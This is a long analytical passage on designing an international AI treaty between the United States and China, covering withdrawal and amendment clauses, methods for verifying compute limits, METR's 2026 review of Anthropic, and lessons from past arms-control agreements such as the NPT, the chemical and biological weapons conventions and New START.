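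Such a schedule could work for a medium-sized country, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to hand its data centres to a body over which the other has a veto. North Korea left the NPT and kept its weapons programme despite severe sanctions, and a great power could resist far more pressure. Scher and colleagues mention other options that don't require a country to cooperate as it leaves. Each country could install a switch that lets the other permanently shut down its clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the parties could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

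Requiring regular approval to keep running looks the most promising for new chips. If each approval lasted 30 days, a departing state could do at most about one-sixth of a six-month project before its chips stopped. But the other side could withhold approval over an unrelated trade dispute, and existing chips would not have the locks that enforce this. A shutdown switch is riskier, because it might be used by a government at the start of a war or by a hacker at any time. Data centres abroad would be safe only as long as the host could resist pressure from both great powers.

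### Changing the rules

AI will change faster than diplomats usually renegotiate treaties. Both MIRI drafts therefore treat changes to technical details, which the agency can propose, separately from amendments to the main text. Both also provide for a review conference every three years. Most technical changes can't wait that long, because a fixed compute cap would lose most of its effect between conferences.

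The universal version would be very difficult to amend. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and a single objection can defeat it. If 150 countries each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, an amendment would have a 22% chance of passing.

The later version solves this by requiring only the council's consent. With two members and the same chance of objection, an amendment would pass 98% of the time. But it would bind every other party, so the United States and China could rewrite the obligations of a country that had joined to limit training, and that country could leave only by giving up its chips. That would discourage the countries whose membership the coalition most needs. A compromise would let the council change technical limits for everyone but require broader consent, perhaps from two-thirds of the parties, for any new obligation.

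The treaty could also make it easier to tighten limits than to relax them. Either leading state could tighten a limit for 30 days if it had evidence of a new danger, while both would have to agree to relax one. A state should need the other's consent to renew its emergency limit, because otherwise a lagging state could freeze the leader's work whenever it liked.

### Research these clauses need

Negotiators could test voting rules before adopting any. Former officials could respond to the same simulated incidents, some of them violations and others false alarms, under majority voting, under consensus and under a rule that excludes the accused state from the vote. Researchers would record how often the officials let a violation pass and how often they punished an innocent state under each rule.

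The withdrawal schedule depends on how long a state would need to build a dangerous system with a given number of chips. Technical teams could estimate this every few months for clusters of several sizes and state how uncertain each estimate is. They could also fit approval locks to a small cluster of new chips, run it for a year and pay outside experts to try to break the locks. The trial should count accidental shutdowns as well as successful attacks, since governments won't depend on chips that fail without warning.

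American and Chinese lawyers need to work on Article XII together. They could examine whether a state can consent in advance to an attack on its data centres, and whether it could later withdraw that consent. Officials from countries outside the two leading powers should say what they would want in return for joining. If most would rather have a vote than computing power, a council of two will struggle to attract the members it needs.

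## Whether compliance could be checked

All these clauses depend on each state noticing when the other breaks them. In the example of states A and B, A gains by secretly deploying unless there is at least an 80% chance that B will discover it and respond in time. That would be hard to achieve, because B's inspectors would have to look for several very different things.

Checking whether a state was complying would require finding AI chips it had hidden and noticing forbidden training runs in data centres it had declared. It would also require telling whether a permitted system was doing forbidden work, such as planning a cyberattack. Dangerous research, such as a search for more efficient training methods, would have to be discovered too, and a few people might do it with very little computing power.

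### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for checks that would work against a state determined to cheat, without exposing its secrets. Under its plan, each state would declare what its chips had been doing. Inspectors would check that the state's models and their outputs came from the declared work, and that the models had the properties the treaty required. They would also check that the declarations covered all the computing time in known data centres, and that the state had no hidden ones.

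The plan has six layers, three of which rely on devices and three on people:

| Layer | What it reveals | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs, models and data the chips used | Models and code, if a rival breaks the protection | Some features are common, but a state could probably get around them |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Whether the data match the declared work | Models and data in transit | Needs development, but could fit existing chips |
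| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running some of the work | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Code and data needed for the re-run | Needs development, but could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblowers | Violations of any kind | Whatever an employee passes on | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Violations, through inconsistent answers | Research plans and methods | Nearly ready |
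| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Whatever the spies find | Already in use |

The layers of verification have different weaknesses. Features inside a chip give the closest view of what it is doing, but a government may not trust a chip that its rival designed. Network taps and power meters give a less close view, but both sides can examine them before installation. Employees may know about a violation that no device would record, but their employer may have chosen them for their loyalty.

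Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that a violator would have to defeat all six. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, three together would miss one in eight and all six would miss fewer than 2%. But if one small, loyal team can deceive whistleblower programmes, interviewers and foreign spies, those three layers may be little better than one. A treaty therefore needs at least some of the layers that rely on devices, which aren't ready.

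Letting companies report on themselves would be much simpler. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, notes that American, Chinese and European rules already include self-reporting, but concludes that it doesn't replace outside checks.

### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with the chips. Each state would declare its stock, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This could begin immediately, and it would reveal the size and layout of a data centre but little about the models inside.

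Chips could also report their location remotely. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 km of the server. This reveals only a rough location, and the owner doesn't have to admit inspectors. However, the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

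Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. A few companies make nearly all the chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because nobody has a complete record of where they are. An AI treaty would need a better count of chips than the United States has of its own exports. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that the US agency that enforces export controls was struggling with its checks in July 2026 because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but IAPS doubts that even this would be enough.

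### The smallest cluster worth monitoring

How accurate the count must be depends on how few chips a cheat would need. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in real training it might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement, takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is 1,000 chips for a month. A patient cheat could manage with far fewer:

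| Time available | Chips needed for 10^24 FLOP | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 960 | 96,000 |
| 6 months | 160 | 16,000 |
| 1 year | 80 | 8,000 |
| 2 years | 40 | 4,000 |

At a realistic speed, about 80 chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, so inspectors would have to monitor every cluster of that size or larger to prevent a secret run of that length. The groups of 16 chips that MIRI's draft exempts would need five years, which leaves a reasonable margin at first.

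The six layers cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, a limit Baker and colleagues chose so that smaller users can keep their privacy. Three thousand chips running for three months could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the six-layer plan would suit a cap of 10^26 FLOP much better than one of 10^24.

Satellites and power records also work better for large clusters. A cluster of 96,000 chips might draw 130 megawatts with cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes, while 80 chips would draw less than a large supermarket. War on the Rocks notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require the owners to hand over records of use. Satellite images expose few secrets, because a rival can already take them. But they can't show what a data centre is computing, and they are unlikely to reveal 80 chips in an office building.

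Small errors in the initial count could matter too. Suppose a country owns five million chips of this kind and inspectors can count them to within 1%. The country could hide 50,000 chips within that margin, enough to perform 10^24 operations in about 14 hours or 10^26 in two months. Inspectors would then also need spies and whistleblowers who could find the missing chips.

### Checking what known chips do

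The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that, without special tools, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the owner records what every chip has done and inspectors check enough of the records to show that the unchecked chip time is too short for a violation.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days a year. Inspectors would have to account for all but 0.8% of that time to rule out a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but they could leave more than three-quarters of it unchecked and still rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP.

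Inspectors can check the records by re-running a random sample of the work. If a fraction *v* of the declared pieces of work conceals a violation, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*. If *v* is 10%, a sample of 30 gives a 96% chance. If *v* is 0.8%, inspectors need a sample of about 200 for an 80% chance and 375 for 95%. These figures assume a re-run always exposes a false record, but researchers still need reliable tests for code and data designed to look innocent.

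Re-running work also requires somebody to see the code and data, or at least to own the computer that processes them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that each side provide computers it trusts. Network taps would record what the original chips exchanged, both sets of computers would repeat part of the work, and the two sides would compare results under rules that limit what each learns. The two sides would not have to agree on one trusted machine, though each side's computers would still need strong protection against theft.

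Cryptography could reduce what inspectors need to see. Lawfare describes how one party could run an agreed program on its private data, then give the other party the result and proof that it used the right program and the right data, without revealing the data. Nvidia's recent chips offer a related feature, confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. The Oxford initiative considers this usable today for less sensitive work at a limited scale, but thinks highly secret work will require serious investment in data-centre security.

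States could make verification easier by banning all training on monitored chips, since inspectors would then only have to check that the chips were running permitted models. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) accepts that this is probably easier than checking whether training stays within a limit, but warns against relying on it too heavily, because checks on training would allow some training to continue. The choice affects which states would sign, because companies would lobby much harder against a treaty that stopped them training any new models than against one that let them keep training small ones.

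### Research that needs few chips

Testing a new idea for training AI may take only a small experiment. Compute accounting would miss such an experiment, so inspectors would rely mainly on people. MIRI's draft would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and enforce the ban through several kinds of checks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their verification measures could leak secrets.

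Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 100 people and 18% with ten. A government can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, and would limit whistleblowers to private reports on specific violations.

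Inspectors can interview researchers without waiting for anyone to volunteer information. They can ask several researchers separately about the same experiment and compare the answers. But inspectors need to know enough about the work to ask good questions, and their questions could reveal what they already know. Better lie detectors might help, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

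These checks might detect an organised research institute, but they are unlikely to detect two people with a good idea. That gap is tolerable if the idea still needs a large training run to become dangerous, because inspectors would have another chance to catch the run. The treaty becomes much less safe if the idea makes a large run unnecessary.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn with a company's help. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

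This access made a difference, because a rival government that had read only Anthropic's public report would have been too relaxed. In that report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, the company considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

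Interviews alone could have misled METR in the other direction. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true, because an experiment that takes less time to write may still have to wait for chips. An inspector would therefore need data as well as honest answers to judge how much faster a company was improving its models.

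However, Anthropic controlled METR's access. It could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but most of the key evidence was redacted, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

A British parliamentary committee tried to learn more. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give it the unredacted report or the missing information, which she called highly commercially sensitive. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. If a company won't share this evidence with the parliament of a friendly country, it is very unlikely to share it with China.

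The most worrying detail for a treaty is that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making AI more capable and making it safer. A treaty clause that limited the share of computing power used for capabilities research would depend on this kind of check. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on AI research needs something similar, even a rule that delays the internal use of a model. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

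Treaty inspectors would need rights that METR lacked. A company shouldn't be able to cancel a check halfway through, or decide afterwards which evidence the other government may see. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, a risk that treaty inspectors shouldn't face. But showing a rival's inspectors everything METR saw would reveal the information Anthropic most wanted to protect. A treaty could instead specify a few narrow questions in advance, such as whether a company had stayed below a compute limit. Inspectors would see the evidence on site and report only the answers.

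The effort took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Permanent teams of that size at ten companies would need only 25 people. Inspecting a company that was trying to deceive its inspectors would take more people, but finding enough of them would still be much easier than getting them the necessary access.

### A joint American and Chinese approach

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on that access together. The Safe AI Forum, which organises international discussions of AI safety, published a paper on the subject on 24 November 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has 12 authors, including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong and the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

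The paper first draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. It then examines how to turn broad aims for governing AI into claims that somebody can check. For example, "this system is safe" is too vague, while "this data centre ran no training job above 10^24 FLOP in March" is specific enough. The paper discusses three kinds of verification, based roughly on people inspecting the work (oversight), cryptographic evidence about it (proof), and monitoring built into the computing system (infrastructure).

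Shih and colleagues treat these approaches as complementary. They note that some methods are more mature than others, and call for more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies before anyone settles on practical arrangements. They pay particular attention to how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. Trust matters because even a device that works perfectly is useless if one government suspects the other of tampering with it.

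The paper commits neither government to anything, but a commentary published by Tsinghua University also shows Chinese interest in verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues for records that reveal any tampering and show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong would also use cryptography to prove facts about a model without revealing its weights or data. These ideas closely resemble Western proposals, so it may be harder to agree on who controls the equipment than on which methods to use.

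### Efficient algorithms, scattered chips and ambiguous uses

Sceptics doubt that any of these methods would keep up with AI. If efficiency tripled every year, then within about a year and a half 16 chips could do what 80 could do at the start. If it grew sixfold a year, this would take less than 11 months. An exemption for small clusters would therefore become dangerous for the same reason that a fixed compute cap loses force. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would work if states adopted it today, but accept that new methods could weaken it.

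A state could also spread its chips among many small sites. Sixty-three exempt groups of 16 chips would have about 1,000 in total, which could perform 10^24 operations in two months even if slow connections halved their speed. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centres.

They also suggest making it hard for scattered chips to work together. A group of 128 chips might exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside world. Sending text to users would take little capacity, since 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, is only 0.4 megabytes a second. But training across several groups involves exchanging updates to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at one megabyte a second.

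Better compression would weaken this limit, so researchers would have to keep testing it. A group of 128 chips could also perform 10^24 operations by itself in about seven and a half months. Slow connections between groups can prevent a much larger run, but enforcing a cap as low as MIRI's would still require checks inside each group.

Forbidden uses are harder to detect because the same request may be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it. The sample rules in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the forum version of Cankaya's paper, include bans on covert influence campaigns and on helping unapproved users with dangerous biology or chemistry. A question about a virus might come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and the text alone may not show which.

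Even an excellent filter would produce more false alarms than inspectors could investigate. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day and one in a million serves a forbidden purpose. A filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 990 correct alarms and about a million false ones each day. Few governments would let a rival read the flagged requests.

The sample rules offer a better starting point by requiring approval for each system before anyone deploys it, even internally. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre so inspectors could watch every copy. Inspectors could then check which model was running and who had access to it, and examine individual requests only in the most dangerous fields. But they would have little chance of proving that a general had used an approved model to plan a war.

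Another difficulty is knowing when to inspect. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* says that new abilities can appear unexpectedly, so an annual audit might come too late. It proposes checks that are built into the chips and could run continuously. That would solve the timing problem, but governments would first have to replace or adapt the chips they already own.

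Some advocates of a treaty think simpler methods would be enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside a company's staff, with access to its hardware and digital records, would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for a large run in a known laboratory, but less so for a secret military site or a small research project.

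David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification technology would let the data centres turn back on. Inspectors can tell fairly easily that a large data centre is drawing no power, but much less easily that it is running only permitted work. Verification technology may therefore affect how much states must give up under an agreement more than whether one is possible. Without it, they would have to forgo many harmless uses of AI to be confident that nobody was breaking the rules.

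### What researchers still need to build

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. It concludes that they could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also thought most methods needed years of research. They were most optimistic about a secure processor attached to existing AI chips, which could compare a chip's memory with its declared work. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

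In Belfield's scenario, states have only two years before a rival can deploy, and engineers would still have to install the devices after testing them. If states waited for a crisis before starting, they would probably have to shut down data centres until the devices were installed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical skills together.

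The computers for re-running work might be fairly cheap. If inspectors repeated 375 pieces of work a year from a data centre with 10,000 chips, and each piece had occupied all the chips for one minute, they would need about 2,600 chip-days, which 100 chips could complete in 26 days. At roughly $30,000 each, those 100 chips would cost about $3 million. The larger costs would probably come from designing secure equipment, protecting it and installing it in every data centre. The treaty would also have to provide for monitoring the inspectors' own computers, because 100 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months.

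Baker and colleagues list the main technical problems. Engineers need network taps and sensors that both sides can examine, enclosures that reveal tampering, and small computing clusters that both sides can guard. Researchers also need to predict how much power a declared task should use, and to tell from the data passing between chips whether the chips did anything else. Amodo, a company that develops verification technology, proposes combining such devices with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, because none of these is reliable enough alone.

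Baker and colleagues also want pilot programmes and "red teams" that try to defeat the equipment. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a small cluster that runs only public models, so that a failure would expose no secrets. One team would hide a harmless training run among ordinary work, the other would try to find it, and then they would swap roles. They should repeat the trial with fewer chips in the hidden run each time, until the inspectors find fewer than four runs in five. Negotiators would then know how small a violation they could expect to catch. The teams should also record every false accusation, because under a real treaty one could lead to sanctions or an attack.

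## What past arms agreements show about keeping a bargain

States have abandoned arms agreements whose inspections worked well and kept others that provided for no inspections. Whether a treaty lasts therefore depends on more than verification.

### What the statistics can tell

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether international treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that over ten years his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier, about 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

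Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or maritime issues. In these fields, enforcement mechanisms, meaning specific penalties that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose, were the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated among few countries also seemed to do better than those among many.

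The review is only a rough guide to arms control. It left out treaties between two countries, a category that includes most nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow and would include a pact between the United States and China. Its finding about transparency is also easy to misapply. Arms inspectors don't punish violations, but they tell other governments when to do so, so penalties could depend on inspections even if inspections alone achieve nothing. The finding about enforcement is more troubling for an AI treaty, because no court or committee can impose a penalty on the United States or China against its will.

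States also choose which treaties to join, which makes any treaty's effect hard to measure. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-studied case in arms control. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counts 13 quantitative studies of the treaty's effect. Six associate the treaty with less proliferation, and seven find mixed results or no significant relationship.

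Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016 by comparing treaty members with non-members that had seemed equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member 1.14%. If each year were independent, the chance of at least one attempt in a decade would be about 50% for a non-member and 11% for a member. But a government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong reason to hide it, so the two groups may have differed in ways nobody could measure. CSIS considers this strong evidence that the treaty works, but thinks a definitive answer may be impossible.

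### Why inspections can make a state less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) begins with a puzzle like Fearon's about war. Rivals could agree to the outcome an arms race would produce and save the cost of the weapons, yet they seldom do. Fear of cheating alone can't explain this, since a state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time. The obstacle to such access is that inspectors also learn other things that may help their government attack.

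Suppose state A promises not to arm and state B checks. B must see enough that cheating isn't worth the risk for A, but not so much that B would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. If the minimum openness B needs is more than the maximum A can safely allow, no deal will hold.

The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In each period, secret work costs A an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to A than being punished, and the most that B can offer A for compliance, over and above what A would get under punishment, is *S*. If B detects secret work with probability *τ*, then (ignoring the discount for delay) A has no reason to cheat when

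(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

If *G* is 100, *S* is 20 and *k* is 1, and secret work has a 5% chance of success in each period, B needs only a 16% chance of detecting it. With a 10% chance of success, B needs 39%, and with a 20% chance, B needs 94%. So faster technical progress requires much more intrusive inspection. If inspections revealed only cheating, A could accept them, and Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

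Iraq shows what happens when inspections reveal much more than weapons. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons work. That office also protected him, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American spies had penetrated the inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

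Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard where spies could watch. They failed to limit military aircraft, which civilian factories could quickly switch to making. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain didn't want inspectors to discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

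The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, shows that better monitoring equipment can save a deal. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't give Soviet inspectors the same access. The negotiators settled for narrower access and a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

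Historians give other reasons for these treaties. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to preserve their joint dominance of the world. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that policymakers have sought disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, often all at once. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state seeking superiority would still want to spend as little as possible on it. Their theory explains which weapons states manage to limit more convincingly than why they start negotiating.

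### What this predicts for data centres

A data centre has more in common with an aircraft factory than with a shipyard. Its owner can switch the chips from serving customers to training a forbidden model without altering the building, and the model's weights and the methods behind it are stored on the same machines. An inspector who copied them could shift the balance of power in an afternoon. Even a plan of the power supply would help a saboteur. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that some limits will be much easier to agree on than others:

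| What the treaty limits | What a rival can see from outside | What inspectors could expose | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large new data centres | Construction and power lines | Little | Battleships, limited without inspections |
| Chips in declared data centres | Little | Location and layout | Missiles leaving a factory, checked by a sensor |
| Large training runs | Almost nothing | Models and methods | Military aircraft, never limited |
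| Research on better methods | Almost nothing | Most of what the researchers know | Iraq's security office, which obstructed inspectors |

Devices that check only one thing, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit, could make training runs as easy to check as missiles leaving a factory. An outside body that reported only violations might also help, but China has good reason to ask who would staff it, because spies infiltrated the weapons inspections in Iraq.

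States could also keep military work out of the data centres they open to inspection. The Iran nuclear deal similarly required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. With AI, however, a state might cheat at the military sites that are closed to inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman mention a cruder solution to the aircraft problem. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that they would not have had to tell military ones from civilian ones. Shutting down all data centres would apply the same idea to AI.

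### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. The authority could license and inspect all other nuclear activities, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

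The balance of power explains this failure better than any technical problem with inspection. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to build more. Some historians blame Baruch for insisting that states give up their veto over punishments for violations. Others think Stalin had already decided to get a bomb and would have rejected any version of the plan. Offering a fairer timetable would at least have tested which view was right.

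The United States now leads in AI by months, a much weaker position than a monopoly, but it could easily repeat Baruch's mistake. If a treaty let American companies keep their best models while foreign inspectors entered Chinese laboratories, China would have to accept what the Soviet Union refused. Negotiators could instead match each inspection with a concession that takes effect the same day.

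### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992.

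The convention gave the Soviet Union almost no reason to expect punishment. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Historians disagree about how far Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were cheating too. If they did believe it, inspections might have reassured them about the Americans as well as exposing Soviet cheating. Governments later spent years drafting an inspection system, but it faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would endanger commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats.

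The convention bans a purpose, so it hasn't lost force over time the way a compute cap does. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that lawyers generally apply such treaties to new techniques, even though the texts don't mention synthetic biology. But laboratories can pursue a forbidden purpose with ordinary equipment, and bans on particular uses of AI have the same problem.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a much better record, although chemistry is also useful to civilians. Its members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last of them in July 2023. Inspectors also visit private chemical plants, and the industry helped design these visits. Companies had a reason to want their governments to join, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. It also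 helped that great powers had better weapons and didn't expect poison gas to win a war against a well-equipped army.

The convention's failures mostly involve undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American strikes, but its air force used chemical weapons again. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which hardly mattered to a government fighting for survival. In March 2018, less than six months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England, and Britain held Russia responsible. In the convention's first 25 years, no member used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another. A member that did so risked being wrong, having to reveal its sources, or facing a retaliatory demand. A right to inspect an AI laboratory could go unused for the same reasons unless the treaty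 made some inspections routine.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and requires its other members to accept inspections, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

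CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out the debate over how much credit the treaty deserves. Pessimists say that it attracted only countries that didn't want a bomb, and that a "scrap of paper" can't restrain one that does. Optimists reply that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty's inspections. North Korea left the treaty before it tested a weapon, which suggests that the inspections were an obstacle. The treaty also gave nuclear power plant operators a reason to press their governments to comply.

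Inspectors still missed a great deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member, might have been less than a year from a nuclear test. Until then, they had checked only the sites that Iraq declared. The IAEA then began searching for hidden activities, and in 1997 it approved stronger inspection powers, which more than 130 countries have since accepted. It still largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

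The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no enforcement system of its own, so governments have enforced it with sanctions and military force. CSIS concludes that the treaty made proliferation harder to carry out and easier to stop. That seems right, but powerful states also worked toward the same result alongside the treaty's inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared a world with many nuclear powers and restrained their own allies. Their collusion can't be the whole explanation, because China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty after the Cold War.

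The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent for an agreement in which the United States and China keep other countries from building dangerous AI. It is much weaker evidence that the two would restrain each other, since the treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons.

### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, with up to 18 inspections a year and regular exchanges of data. It came into force in 2011, and the inspections worked largely as planned until the pandemic halted them in 2020. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine, though it said it would respect the numerical limits. The treaty permitted a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it expired in February 2026.

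Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits while Russia and the United States worked out a successor. President Trump turned this down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for an agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a handshake deal, reported at the time, to do nothing drastic for six months. By December there were still no negotiations on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

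Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said their joint declaration set no ambitious goals. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, points out that their three countries, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

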